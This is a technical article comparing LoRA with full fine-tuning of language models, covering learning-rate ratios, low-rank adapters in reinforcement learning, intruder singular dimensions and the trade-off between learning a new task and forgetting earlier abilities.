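The best learning rate for LoRA is usually about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. Biderman and colleagues found this on Llama 2, and Thinking Machines found it again in a search over 14 Llama and Qwen models, with a fitted ratio of 9.8. For runs of less than about 100 steps, Thinking Machines suggest a ratio nearer 15. An adapter learns slowly at first because $B$ starts at zero, and a short run ends before learning speeds up.

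Nobody has derived the ratio of ten. Thinking Machines tried, but got a ratio of the model's hidden size (the length of the list of numbers that passes from layer to layer) divided by $2\alpha$. For Llama 3.1 8B with $\alpha = 32$, that is 4,096 / 64 = 64, which is far too high.

The ratio between the best learning rates for LoRA and full fine-tuning also depends on how the adapter is initialized and scaled. In *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026) reversed the usual initialization so that $B$ starts random and $A$ starts at zero, and stopped dividing the update by the rank. The best rate for LoRA was then close to the best rate for full fine-tuning on most of the models they tried. With the usual initialization and the division by rank, the best LoRA rate was much higher. A developer can therefore use their setup to find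 a good rate with LoRA, which takes less compute, and reuse it for full fine-tuning.

Their theory explains part of this. For a model of width $n$, the best learning rate should fall in proportion to $1/n$ for full fine-tuning and the reversed adapter, but only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for the usual adapter. The ratio of the usual adapter's best rate to that of full fine-tuning should then grow in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$. Thinking Machines found no such growth across their 14 models, but a coarse search could miss it because quadrupling the width would only double the ratio. For now, a ratio of ten is a good starting point for the standard setup.

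Getting the ratio right is not enough, as a comparison of safety classifiers illustrates. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) trained a 400-million-weight model on about 29,000 examples to label prompts as safe or unsafe. Following the tenfold rule, they set the learning rates in advance at 0.0002 for LoRA and 0.00002 for full fine-tuning. They ran each method with 15 random seeds, which vary the data order and the random starting weights.

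Full fine-tuning scored 84.63% on average and LoRA 82.57%. The team had decided beforehand to call the methods equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lay entirely between −2 and +2 percentage points. The interval ran from 1.17 to 2.95 points, so the equivalence test was inconclusive, although full fine-tuning clearly scored higher.

The team then tried six learning rates for each method on separate validation data. The best rate for each was a quarter of its original rate, so the ratio between the two was still exactly ten. At the original rates, which were too high for both methods, LoRA was 3.4 points below its best validation score and full fine-tuning was only 0.2 points below its own. When the team repeated the main comparison at the new rates, LoRA scored 84.45% and full fine-tuning 84.07%, which counted as equivalent. If the team had stopped after the first 15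 seeds, they would have attributed the effect of a badly chosen learning rate to LoRA itself.

Alderete and colleagues didn't tune the learning rates for a second model, which generates text. Full fine-tuning beat LoRA by 2.7 points when this model generated only a verdict. They expected the gap to widen when the model also had to write a one-sentence reason after the verdict, since the adapter would have more to learn. Instead, LoRA improved by 4 points and the gap vanished. Replacing the reason with a meaningless sentence of the same length did not help. Evidently the adapter had spare capacity, and LoRA had trailed because the training examples weren't informative enough.

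### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning gives an adapter much less to store. In the policy-gradient algorithms that Thinking Machines consider, the update from each answer has the form

$$G = S \cdot \mathrm{Adv}$$

where $S$ is the gradient of the answer's log-probability and $\mathrm{Adv}$, the advantage, is a single number for how much better the answer scored than the model's other attempts. $S$ depends only on the model and on what it wrote. All the new information about which answers earn a reward comes through the advantage, so

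$$I(G; R \mid h) \le H(\mathrm{Adv})$$

The left side is the information the update contains about the reward rule $R$, given the training history $h$, and the right side is the entropy of the advantage. If an answer is simply right or wrong, this entropy is at most about one bit, however long the answer is. It falls to about half a bit per answer when the model gets nine answers in ten right, and to zero when the model never succeeds.

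In one experiment, Thinking Machines used about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each, which provide at most 320,000 bits of information, or one bit per answer. A rank-1 adapter on Llama 3.1 8B has 3 million weights, which would be enough to store this even if each held far less than two bits. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained on about 5.3 million answers, and Thinking Machines predicts that a low-rank adapter could reproduce its results. This prediction needs testing, because training may not find a good low-rank update even if the adapter has enough capacity.

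Thinking Machines' own experiments support this claim. On Llama 3.1 8B, rank-1 adapters reached the same peak reward as full fine-tuning on two sets of mathematics problems. On Qwen3 8B, with harder problems and the best learning rate for each setting, the learning curves were almost identical at every rank. Hugging Face, which maintains widely used training software, reproduced the rank-1 result on a model with 3 billion weights.

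Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further, training only a handful of numbers. Their method multiplies these by fixed random matrices and can share the result across every layer of the model. Reinforcement learning with 13 trained numbers raised a 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, and 120 numbers brought it to 95%. SFT with 13 and 120 trained numbers reached only 83% and 84%. Morris and colleagues suggest that SFT has to fit everything in an example, including its incidental wording, while a reward singles out what matters for a correct answer.

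Qwen models may have been pretrained on similar problems, so training the 13 numbers probably brought out an ability they mostly had already. On a broader set of six mathematics tests, training 196 numbers raised the average from 40.3% to 53.2%, compared with 55.2% for full fine-tuning. The gap was larger for a version of Qwen2.5 specialised in mathematics, where training about 100,000 numbers gave 55.0% and full fine-tuning gave 59.5%.

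Two other studies are less favourable to LoRA. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, trained a 1.5-billion-weight reasoning model that had averaged 40.5% on mathematics tests. Full fine-tuning raised this to 44.9%, and LoRA at rank 32 raised it to 42.5%. DoRA, a variant that trains the size of each column of a weight matrix separately from its direction, reached 46.6%. They report that rank 1 was too small. But their main comparison used one learning rate for all the methods, and if the best rates differ by a factor of ten, a shared rate can't suit both LoRA and full fine-tuning.

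Kazakov and Javat (2026), in *Structure Over Scale*, found that LoRA can also fail at high ranks. They trained Qwen3 8B on difficult mathematics, and LoRA scored between 76% and 79% at ranks from 1 to 32. Full fine-tuning scored 77.3%, a difference within the variation between seeds. LoRA dropped to 73.1% at rank 64 and collapsed to 4.7% at rank 128. Doubling the batch size made rank 64 collapse too. It also halved the number of training steps, but rank 8 still reached 64% with that same number of steps.

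Raising the rank increases an adapter's capacity, so the collapse must come from the training process. Kazakov and Javat used the same learning rate and the same $\alpha$ at every rank, and they acknowledge that tuning each rank separately could move the point of collapse. Thinking Machines tuned the learning rate for each setting and saw no collapse on the same base model. Chen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning is in general more sensitive to the learning rate than SFT, since a rate that is too low or too high substantially lowers the final reward. Raising the rank as a precaution may therefore make a reinforcement learning run less stable, and would gain little, because low-rank adapters already have more capacity than they need to learn from the reward.

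## How each method changes the weights

Full fine-tuning and LoRA can bring a model to the same test score through quite different changes to its weights, because the score depends only on the model's answers and many sets of weights give the same answers. Suppose that every input a weight matrix receives during a task lies in a limited set of directions. Two updates to the matrix that act the same on those directions and differently on all the others will produce identical results on the task, but perhaps very different results on other text.

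The two methods diverge from the first training step. With plain gradient descent at learning rate $\eta$, full fine-tuning changes the matrix by $-\eta G$. LoRA, whose $B$ starts at zero, changes it by

$$-\eta\left(\frac{\alpha}{r}\right)^2 G A^T A$$

The factor $A^TA$ removes every part of the gradient outside the $r$ input directions covered by the random matrix $A$. Later steps can replace these directions with better ones.

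### Counting intruder dimensions

In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024), Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues looked for the effect of this difference in finished models. They trained RoBERTa-base, a small language model, on six classification tasks and examined the Llama 2 checkpoints that Biderman and colleagues had released. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, RoBERTa scored 87.5% after full fine-tuning and 87.0% with a rank-8 adapter.

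For each weight matrix, the team computed the singular value decomposition before and after tuning. They took the ten tuned singular vectors with the largest singular values and measured the cosine similarity between each one and every original singular vector. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. A tuned vector is an intruder dimension if its highest similarity to any original vector is below a chosen threshold, such as 0.5.

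A vector can have low similarity to every original singular vector, even though those vectors together span the whole space, because it can be a mixture of small amounts of thousands of them. In 4,096 dimensions, an equal mixture of all the original vectors has a cosine similarity of only $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or about 0.016, with each.

After full fine-tuning, nearly all the leading singular vectors still matched a vector from the original weights, with a similar singular value. LoRA inserted new vectors, called intruders, among the original ones and pushed those down the order. In Llama 2, intruders appeared at adapter ranks up to 256, but a rank-2,048 adapter trained on mathematics had none. In RoBERTa, they appeared consistently at ranks up to 16. Merging the adapter into the weights doesn't remove the intruders, since they were measured in the merged matrix.

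An intruder dimension begins with a small singular value, which grows relative to the others as training continues. Higher learning rates produced more intruders, and so did keeping $\alpha$ at 8 for every rank instead of setting it to twice the rank. The random seed made almost no difference. Freezing $A$ with all its singular values equal and training only $B$ produced far fewer intruders. Multiplying two trained matrices exaggerates directions that are already strong in both, which probably helps create intruders.

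The methods differ most clearly in the leading vectors. When Shuttleworth and colleagues looked further down the order in Llama 2 models tuned on code, LoRA and full fine-tuning had similar numbers of unmatched vectors.

### Shrinking the intruders

Models with more intruders also forgot more. In RoBERTa runs at several learning rates, the number of intruders had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the loss on a sample of pretraining text. In Llama 2 the correlation was 0.59. A high learning rate could cause both the intruders and the forgetting, so the team changed the intruders directly. In each matrix that had any, they took the one with the largest singular value $\sigma$ and rescaled it:

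$$W' = W_0 + \Delta W + (\lambda - 1)\,\sigma u v^T$$

Here $W_0$ is the original matrix, $\Delta W$ is the update, and $u$ and $v$ are the intruder's output and input directions. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 leaves the weights unchanged, and setting it to 0 removes the intruder. The table gives the results for Llama 2 7B. Forgetting is how much fine-tuning raised the loss on pretraining text, and all figures are percentage changes from the unmodified tuned model.

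| Training data | Rank | Accuracy, $\lambda=0.7$ | Forgetting, $\lambda=0.7$ | Accuracy, $\lambda=0.3$ | Forgetting, $\lambda=0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 16 | −2.7 | −28.2 | −15.0 | −46.5 |
| Mathematics | 64 | +0.3 | −14.2 | −5.8 | −29.1 |
| Mathematics | 256 | +0.5 | −15.5 | −0.1 | −33.3 |
| Code | 16 | −0.1 | −13.2 | −1.6 | −37.5 |
| Code | 64 | +0.3 | −4.3 | −5.0 | −12.7 |
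| Code | 256 | −0.9 | −7.0 | −4.3 | −12.8 |

Slightly weakening the intruders reduced accuracy little and reversed between 4% and 28% of the forgetting. Weakening them further reversed more of it, but the effect on accuracy varied widely. The rank-256 mathematics model recovered a third of what it had forgotten and lost almost no accuracy, while the rank-16 model lost 15% of its accuracy. Some intruders evidently help with the task, though most are stronger than the task requires.

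As a control, the team shrank a neighbouring singular vector that came from pretraining. In RoBERTa, this increased forgetting and reduced task accuracy more sharply, so shrinking just any strong vector doesn't produce the benefit. However, shrinking any part of an adapter's update moves the weights back towards the base model, and the control doesn't rule out that this alone reduces forgetting.

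### The strength at which an intruder appears

A matrix can absorb a weak addition without acquiring a new leading direction. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, proved a version of this for large random matrices: a low-rank addition shifts the extreme singular values only if its own singular values exceed a critical threshold. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, applied the result to real language models. They multiplied a trained adapter by an adjustable strength $s$, giving $W + s\gamma BA$, and predicted that the first intruder appears at

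$$s^* = \frac{\theta}{\gamma\,\sigma_1(BA)}$$

- $\gamma$ is LoRA's usual scaling factor, $\alpha/r$.
- $\sigma_1(BA)$ is the largest singular value of the product $BA$.
- $\theta$ is the critical strength, which depends only on the singular values of the original matrix $W$.

The trained adapter has $s = 1$, so the matrix should already contain an intruder if $s^*$ is below 1. If $s^*$ is above 1, someone would have to scale the adapter up to produce one.

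For a square matrix with $p$ singular values $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_p$, the critical strength is

$$\theta = \frac{1}{\varphi(z_0)}, \qquad \varphi(z) = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\frac{z}{z^2-\sigma_i^2}$$

where $z_0$ is a point just above the largest singular value. (Rectangular matrices need an extra term.) The formula assumes that the adapter's directions are random relative to those of $W$.

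For example, if a large square matrix has singular values evenly spaced from 0 to 10, the sum is close to $\frac{1}{20}\ln\frac{z+10}{z-10}$. At $z_0 = 10.1$, this is 0.265, so $\theta$ is about 3.8. An adapter with $\gamma = 2$ and $\sigma_1(BA) = 1$ has $s^* = 3.8/2 = 1.9$, so it creates no intruder unless someone nearly doubles its strength. If $\sigma_1(BA)$ is 3, $s^*$ is about 0.63, so the trained adapter is already past the threshold.

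The critical strength in this example is well below the matrix's largest singular value of 10, because the new leading direction mixes the added direction with many old ones, and their strengths combine. Shuttleworth and colleagues sketched a simpler condition, that the addition be stronger than the largest singular value, which is sufficient to create an intruder but not necessary.

The result also depends somewhat on the evaluation point $z_0$. It has to be above the largest singular value, because the sum becomes infinite there, but the theory doesn't specify how far above. In the example, moving $z_0$ from 0.1% to 3% above the largest singular value raises $\theta$ from 2.6 to 4.7. Xie and Alanwar tried a wider range on real models and found that $\theta$ typically varied by a factor of 2.2 to 2.4 in standard text-generating models.

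### Testing the prediction

The test covered 18 adapters on seven base models, at ranks 16 and 256. For each of 9,840 adapted matrices, the team tried 25 values of $s$ and recorded the value at which the first intruder appeared. The prediction was within a factor of two for 82% of the matrices, above the 70% pass mark the team had set before running the scans. The figure was 81% on six adapters that other people had trained and published.

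The 82% is less impressive than it sounds because thresholds within one adapter tend to be similar. Assigning every matrix its adapter's median threshold scores 83%, although this requires running the scans first. The simpler condition from Shuttleworth and colleagues scores 71%, but it ranks the matrices within an adapter slightly better than the new formula does.

Better evidence comes from predicting which matrices contain an intruder when the adapter runs at its trained strength. Given one matrix with an intruder and one without, the formula ranks them correctly 89% of the time. A refined version, which combines two ways of choosing where the spectrum ends, came within a factor of two for 98% of the matrices. Xie and Alanwar chose that combination after seeing their own results, but it then reached 99.7% on the six outside adapters.

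Real intruders usually appeared at a lower strength than predicted, by a factor of 1.2 to 1.5. Most of this difference arises because trained updates don't point in random directions and because an adapter has many components, any of which may cross the threshold first.

Under the same training recipe at rank 256, the share of matrices with an intruder ranged from 0% in OLMo-2 to 91% in Mistral, with 8–17% in Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 and 45% in Mamba (a model with no attention layers). The share also depended on the learning rate. Halving the learning rate reduced Mistral's share from 91% to 27%, with no loss of accuracy on mathematics problems, and cutting it to an eighth of the original reduced the share to 0%.

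The thresholds also helped predict forgetting. The team amplified each of 16 adapters and measured the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text, which is the exponential of the average log loss per token. An adapter's median threshold had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the strength at which perplexity reached 1.5 times the base model's.

They also tested whether the location of an update matters apart from its size. In one version of Mistral they amplified only the matrices that the formula placed above the threshold, and in another only those below it, with the same total change each time. Perplexity rose from 4.9 to 9,340 in the first version and to 39 in the second, so the size of the update can't explain all the damage. On Qwen and Llama, however, the first version did only about 1.5 times as much damage as the second, so the extreme result may be peculiar to Mistral.

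### Why full fine-tuning stays below the threshold

The threshold applies to the largest singular value of an update, which gets smaller when the same total change is spread over more directions. In the worked example, an update of size 6 in a single random direction exceeds the threshold of 3.8. If the update is spread evenly over 400 directions, its strength in each is $6/\sqrt{400} = 0.3$, far below the threshold.

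Xie and Alanwar tested this by applying artificial updates of equal size to Qwen matrices. Updates concentrated in one random direction produced an intruder in every matrix, at the predicted strength. Updates spread over 16 random directions required about three times the strength to produce one. Updates aligned with the leading original singular vectors never produced an intruder, because they only strengthened directions already there.

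The team then fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same data they had used for LoRA. The updates spread over roughly 385 directions in Qwen and 345 in Llama. The largest new component in a typical matrix reached only 0.5% of the critical strength in Qwen and 0.8% in Llama, and almost no matrices had intruders.

Spreading alone can't explain such a wide margin. If an update is spread over 385 directions instead of concentrated in one, its largest singular value is still at least $1/\sqrt{385}$, or about a twentieth, as large. Some of the update may have reinforced the leading original directions, and the measurement excluded changes along those directions. Full fine-tuning may also have changed the weights less overall, because it usually runs at a much lower learning rate.

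The training objective also affects the weights. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared models tuned with SFT to models tuned with reinforcement learning that had similar mathematics scores. SFT rotated the leading singular directions much more than reinforcement learning did. *ISO* (2026) reports a similar contrast, but it compared each tuned singular vector only with the original vector of the same rank. With that method, one inserted vector can make all those below it look changed, so Shuttleworth and colleagues compared each tuned vector with every original one.

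### Forgetting without intruders

Intruder dimensions can cause forgetting, but they are not the only cause. Full fine-tuning produces almost none of them, yet it generally forgot more than LoRA in the single-task comparisons by Shuttleworth and colleagues. LoRA could forget more at high learning rates or over a sequence of tasks.

Counting unmatched directions can also fail to predict forgetting within LoRA. In *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off*, Sawada and Goyal (2026) added a penalty that made adapters spread their updates more evenly. A small Qwen model fine-tuned with the penalty had a perplexity of 14.6 on Wikipedia text, compared with 19.6 without it. Yet unmatched directions accounted for 97% of the matrices' total singular value with the penalty and 96% without it. Training the same matrices without a low-rank restriction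 gave 94%.

These percentages don't contradict the earlier counts, because Sawada and Goyal examined every singular vector and required a cosine similarity of 0.9 for a match. Their measure also depends partly on an arbitrary choice of basis for directions with a singular value of zero. The reduced forgetting fits the threshold explanation, since spreading an update more evenly makes its largest component smaller. But limiting the size of the update gave similar benefits, and their experiments can't separate the two effects.

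Another approach predicts forgetting from the model's outputs. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) measured how far tuning moved the output probabilities on the new task, using the KL divergence between the original and tuned models. In a small image classifier, KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while the largest singular value of the weight change explained 58%. In language models, KL divergence explained 71%.

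Later evidence for a link between KL divergence and forgetting is weaker. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), a larger divergence often went with less forgetting on one of two datasets, though each comparison had only six runs. Shenfeld and colleagues also acknowledge that they don't know why a larger divergence on a new task damages old abilities, even where the correlation is strong.

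*Optimizer-Model Consistency* offers a possible mechanism that would apply to both update methods. Near the end of pretraining, the loss on pretraining text is close to a minimum, so a small change $\Delta$ to the weights raises it by approximately

$$\frac{1}{2}\Delta^T H \Delta$$

where $H$ describes how steeply the loss curves in each direction. One large change in a steep direction could then do as much damage as many small ones, which would allow both LoRA with intruders and full fine-tuning without them to cause forgetting. Neither Shuttleworth and colleagues nor Xie and Alanwar measured this curvature along the intruders, so it remains unclear whether intruders do damage because they point in unusually steep directions or simply because they are large.

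## How much earlier ability each method loses

When developers tune each method to learn a new task as well as possible, LoRA usually forgets less than full fine-tuning. But full fine-tuning also forgets less at a lower learning rate, so LoRA's advantage is smaller than it first appears. In several experiments that compared models that had learned equally well, the gap shrank or disappeared, and LoRA sometimes forgot more over a sequence of tasks.

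### Llama 2 on code and mathematics

The belief that LoRA protects earlier abilities comes largely from the code and mathematics experiments by Biderman and colleagues. Their retention score is average accuracy on three multiple-choice tests. HellaSwag tests whether the model can pick the likeliest continuation of an everyday event, WinoGrande tests whether it can work out what a pronoun refers to, and ARC-Challenge tests whether it can answer grade-school science questions. After one pass of LoRA training on the programming questions, models still scored about 65%, compared with about 33% for random guessing.

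| Training data | LoRA, rank 256: new task | LoRA: retention | Full: new task | Full: retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python code, 20 billion tokens | 22.4% | 61.7% | 26.3% | 54.5% |
| Programming questions (LoRA 4 passes, full 8) | 49.8% | 63.1% | 49.7% | 44.6% |
| Mathematical web pages, 20 billion tokens | 20.2% | 61.6% | 29.3% | 61.8% |
| Mathematics questions (LoRA 4 passes, full 2) | 62.5% | 59.9% | 64.1% | 59.9% |

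LoRA kept far more of the model's earlier ability when the training was on code. After training on the programming questions, the two models wrote working programs equally often, but the fully fine-tuned model had lost about two thirds of its margin over guessing. Some of this gap comes from longer training, since full fine-tuning took eight passes through the data to reach its best score and LoRA took four. After four passes each, retention was 63.1% for LoRA and 51.2% for full fine-tuning.

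In the mathematics experiments, by contrast, full fine-tuning on web pages learned much more than LoRA and forgot no more. On the mathematics questions, it scored higher than LoRA at the same retention. Retention remained close even after 16 passes, at 56.7% for LoRA and 55.9% for full fine-tuning. Biderman and colleagues concluded that LoRA seems to offer the better trade-off for code and full fine-tuning for mathematics.

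Training on Tülu-v2-mix, the general instruction dataset, caused little forgetting with either method. Full fine-tuning caused less forgetting than LoRA after two passes through the data, but more after six.

The team also checked whether ordinary ways of restraining full fine-tuning would preserve the model's earlier abilities as well as LoRA does. They tried weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, and attention dropout, which randomly disables parts of the attention layers during training. Neither reduced forgetting. The main comparison didn't include lowering the learning rate, which is a simpler restraint.

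### The trade-off curve

The dispute is easiest to follow on a chart where each dot is a checkpoint. A dot is higher if the model has learned more of the new task, and further right if it has kept more of its old abilities. The base model is at the bottom right, and training generally moves the model up and to the left. One checkpoint beats another if it is both higher and further right. The checkpoints that no other checkpoint beats form the trade-off curve, also called the Pareto frontier.

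Each learning rate produces a different path on the chart. At a high rate, the path rises quickly but moves far to the left as the model loses earlier ability. At a low rate, it stays closer to the right edge but may not rise as high. For each method, Biderman and colleagues chose the rate at which the model learned the new task best, so their comparison shows one path per method and training length.

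*Optimizer-Model Consistency* describes experiments that extended earlier comparisons to checkpoints from throughout training at a range of learning rates. On GPT-2 small (124 million weights), for every LoRA checkpoint there was a full fine-tuning checkpoint that forgot less and learned at least as much. Higher-rank adapters generally came closer to full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning also had the better tradeoff between learning and forgetting on Llama 2 7B, trained for one pass on the same mathematics questions that Biderman and colleagues used.

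When the team kept only the learning rate that gave each method its highest score on the new task, they reproduced the earlier finding that LoRA learns less and forgets less. Both results can be true because full fine-tuning can forget more at its highest score, yet still learn more than LoRA for the same amount of forgetting. LoRA will therefore forget less when each method is tuned for its highest score, but someone satisfied with LoRA's score could get it from full fine-tuning at a lower learning rate and lose no more earlier ability.

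This result holds only when full fine-tuning uses the same type of optimizer as pretraining. GPT-2 models pretrained with AdamW, a common version of Adam, had a better trade-off between learning and forgetting when fine-tuned with AdamW than with Muon, a newer optimizer. For models pretrained with Muon, the reverse was true. Fine-tuning with plain gradient descent caused much more forgetting for the same amount of learning.

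The proposed explanation starts from the curvature argument in the previous section. With some further approximations, the forgetting caused by changing one layer's weights by $\Delta W$ is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \Delta W x \rVert^2\right]$$

where $x$ is the input that the layer receives when the model reads pretraining text, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over that text. An update does no harm, by this measure, if it leaves the layer's output on old text unchanged. AdamW and Muon leave different patterns in $x$. AdamW, for example, tends to produce inputs with a few large entries and many small ones. The theory predicts that updates from the same optimizer suit the pattern it created, and that LoRA's low-rank updates generally don't.

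The learning rate is a likelier explanation for the earlier results than a mismatched optimizer. A mismatch probably doesn't explain them, because Biderman and colleagues fine-tuned with LionW, and *Optimizer-Model Consistency* puts Lion in the same family as Adam.

The challenge is weakest for code, where LoRA did best. On Llama 2 7B, the new experiments covered only mathematics, where Biderman and colleagues had already found a better trade-off for full fine-tuning. The new evidence on code comes from GPT-2 small and measures prediction loss rather than whether generated programs work. A lower learning rate might also close the 18-point retention gap on programming questions in the 7B model, but these experiments didn't test that.

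### Forgetting at equal training loss

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, fully fine-tuned four models of about a billion weights each on a dataset of assistant conversations and tracked their average score on six tests of general ability. At any given training loss, the models trained at higher learning rates had lost more general ability. This rules out the explanation that a lower learning rate reduces forgetting only because the model learns less.

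The team also measured how far the main directions of the model's internal activity had rotated from those of the base model. At equal loss, higher learning rates again produced more rotation. The team traced this to individual training steps, where doubling the step size roughly doubles the rotation but less than doubles the reduction in loss. Larger steps therefore cause more rotation for the same reduction in loss.

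Suppose that a step of size $a$ rotates the activity by $a$ units and lowers the loss by $a - a^2/2$. A step of 0.2 lowers the loss by 0.18, which is about 1.1 units of rotation per unit of loss removed. A step of 1 lowers the loss by 0.5, which raises that ratio to 2. A model that takes many small steps can therefore reach the same loss with less disruption.

Although Rofin and colleagues didn't train adapters, and LoRA learning rates are on a different scale, their results fit what Shuttleworth and colleagues saw on RoBERTa, where LoRA lost its advantage over full fine-tuning at high learning rates. Adapters with the scaling factor $\alpha$ fixed at 8 also forgot much more than those with $\alpha$ set to twice the rank, though both were equally accurate on the new task.

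### Comparisons at equal learning

In *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) compared full fine-tuning and low-rank adaptation after the model had learned almost exactly the same amount with each. They tested the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model on questions from four multiple-choice tests, trained it on the ones it got wrong, and then counted how many of those it answered correctly and how many of its earlier correct answers it had lost.

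| Test | Learned, full | Learned, LoRA | Forgotten, full | Forgotten, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 168 | 168 | 188 | 176 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 191 | 193 | 264 | 286 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 104 | 104 | 88 | 79 |
| CommonsenseQA | 86 | 86 | 163 | 164 |

Across the four tests, full fine-tuning lost 703 correct answers and LoRA lost 705. Small differences on individual tests went both ways.

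The comparison didn't test either method at its best, because it used plain gradient descent and a rank-16 adapter on the attention layers only. In a separate experiment on the MMLU questions, full fine-tuning with Adam learned 647 answers and forgot 203. It learned nearly four times as many as full fine-tuning with plain gradient descent and forgot only slightly more. Yang and colleagues didn't report results for LoRA with Adam. Their result shows that a low-rank update isn't enough to prevent forgetting, but a well-tuned adapter might still do better or worse than well-tuned full fine-tuning.

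LoRA can also learn more and forget more than ordinary training. Sawada and Goyal trained the half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on a mixture of mathematics, translation and instructions in Hausa. LoRA at the largest possible rank reached a perplexity (lower is better) of 4.8 on the training mixture and 19.6 on Wikipedia text. Ordinary training of the same matrices, without the low-rank product, reached 5.6 and 16.6 in a single run. Since each method did better on one measure, these results don't settle which has the better trade-off between learning and forgetting. More tightly constrained adapters kept Wikipedia perplexity near 13, but mostly because they learned little, with perplexities of about 10 or 11 on the training mixture.

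*Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) reports that ordinary LoRA training substantially reduced a model's earlier abilities. Adding a penalty on changes that would disturb those abilities reduced this loss by about four percentage points. With a stronger penalty, the model forgot less, but it also learned less or learned more slowly.

### Several tasks in a row

*Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (Pandey, 2026) reports much less forgetting with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. Pandey trained BERT-base, a small language model from 2018, on four classification tasks in turn, and measured how far accuracy on each earlier task fell from its level just after training on that task. Over five seeds, accuracy fell by an average of 19.9 percentage points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 with a rank-8 LoRA adapter. When Pandey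 repeated the experiment with RoBERTa, the average falls were 24.2 and 1.7 points.

Yet the fully fine-tuned BERT was more accurate at the end, averaging 64.5% across the tasks compared with 59.5% for LoRA. If these averages cover all four tasks, adding back the forgotten accuracy gives the average score just after training on each task, about 79% for full fine-tuning and 60% for LoRA. A model that always gave the most common answer would score about 60% on these four tasks, so the LoRA model may have learned too little to lose much accuracy.

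The learning rate probably explains much of this. Pandey used 0.00002 for both methods, although LoRA usually needs about ten times the rate of full fine-tuning. Pandey also applied the adapter only to the query and value matrices. In a follow-up experiment without LoRA, Pandey froze different shares of the weights, and forgetting dropped sharply once more than about 95% were frozen. A model with only its final classifier trained forgot nearly as little as one trained with LoRA. Pandey reasonably concludes that freezing most of the model matters more than the low-rank form of the update.

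Shuttleworth and colleagues found the opposite when they trained RoBERTa on six tasks in sequence. For LoRA, they merged the adapter into the weights after each task and started a new one. Before each test, they retrained the small classifier for that task, so the scores reflected what the rest of the model had kept. LoRA and full fine-tuning were equally accurate on the first task, but performance on earlier tasks fell much faster with LoRA at every rank, and fastest at low ranks. Each new adapter added intruder dimensions, which the team believes caused the extra forgetting.

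This procedure resembles a post-training pipeline in which a developer runs several LoRA stages and merges after each one. An advantage measured after one stage may therefore not last to the end of the pipeline. However, training RoBERTa on classification tasks is very different from training a chatbot, and *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* does not include a comparable test on a large generative model. Developers can also avoid the accumulation by keeping a separate adapter for each task, as the team suggests.

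### LoRA against its alternatives

LoRA tends to forget less than other methods that train few weights. Li, Lu and Liu (2026), in *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?*, compared six such methods on Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They tuned the learning rate separately for each method, ran three seeds, and measured forgetting as the rise in loss on Wikipedia text. LoRA forgot least in both coding comparisons and in four of the six mathematics comparisons, while scoring competitively on the new tasks.

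After training on code, Llama's loss on Wikipedia rose by 0.011 with LoRA and 0.043 with PiSSA, a LoRA variant that starts the adapter from the strongest singular directions of the original matrix. PiSSA also scored higher on one of the two coding tests, 40.5% to 37.0%, so some of its extra forgetting may have accompanied extra learning. On Qwen at the smallest adapter size, however, LoRA forgot more than any other method, after the search selected a high learning rate for it.

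The main results have no full fine-tuning baseline, so they support LoRA as a default among low-compute methods but don't show that it retains more than full fine-tuning. The results also depend heavily on the base model. LoRA training on the same code raised the loss by only 0.0016 on Qwen, about a seventh of the rise on Llama. This ratio is rough because the two models tokenize text differently, but it is larger than the gap between the best and worst methods on either model.

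### What a fair comparison holds fixed

In a fair comparison, both methods start from the same checkpoint and train on the same data. Researchers then either compare models that have learned the new task equally well or plot each method's full trade-off between learning the new task and keeping earlier abilities. Matching the number of training steps isn't enough, because LoRA often learns more slowly. Pandey's results suggest that matching learning rates is even worse.

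The learning rate search has to include rates below the one that learns the new task best, because full fine-tuning forgets less at those rates. Each method also needs a suitable optimizer, and the adapter needs enough rank, a sensible scaling factor and to be applied to the MLP layers. If the model will go through several stages, the comparison should run all of them and merge the adapters at the same points as the real pipeline.

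Few published comparisons are this careful, even between LoRA and its variants. Li and colleagues reviewed 64 papers that introduced or tested such methods. Only seven clearly used separate validation data to choose among at least three learning rates for each method. Only nine clearly repeated training for both the new method and its main competitor and reported the variation between runs.

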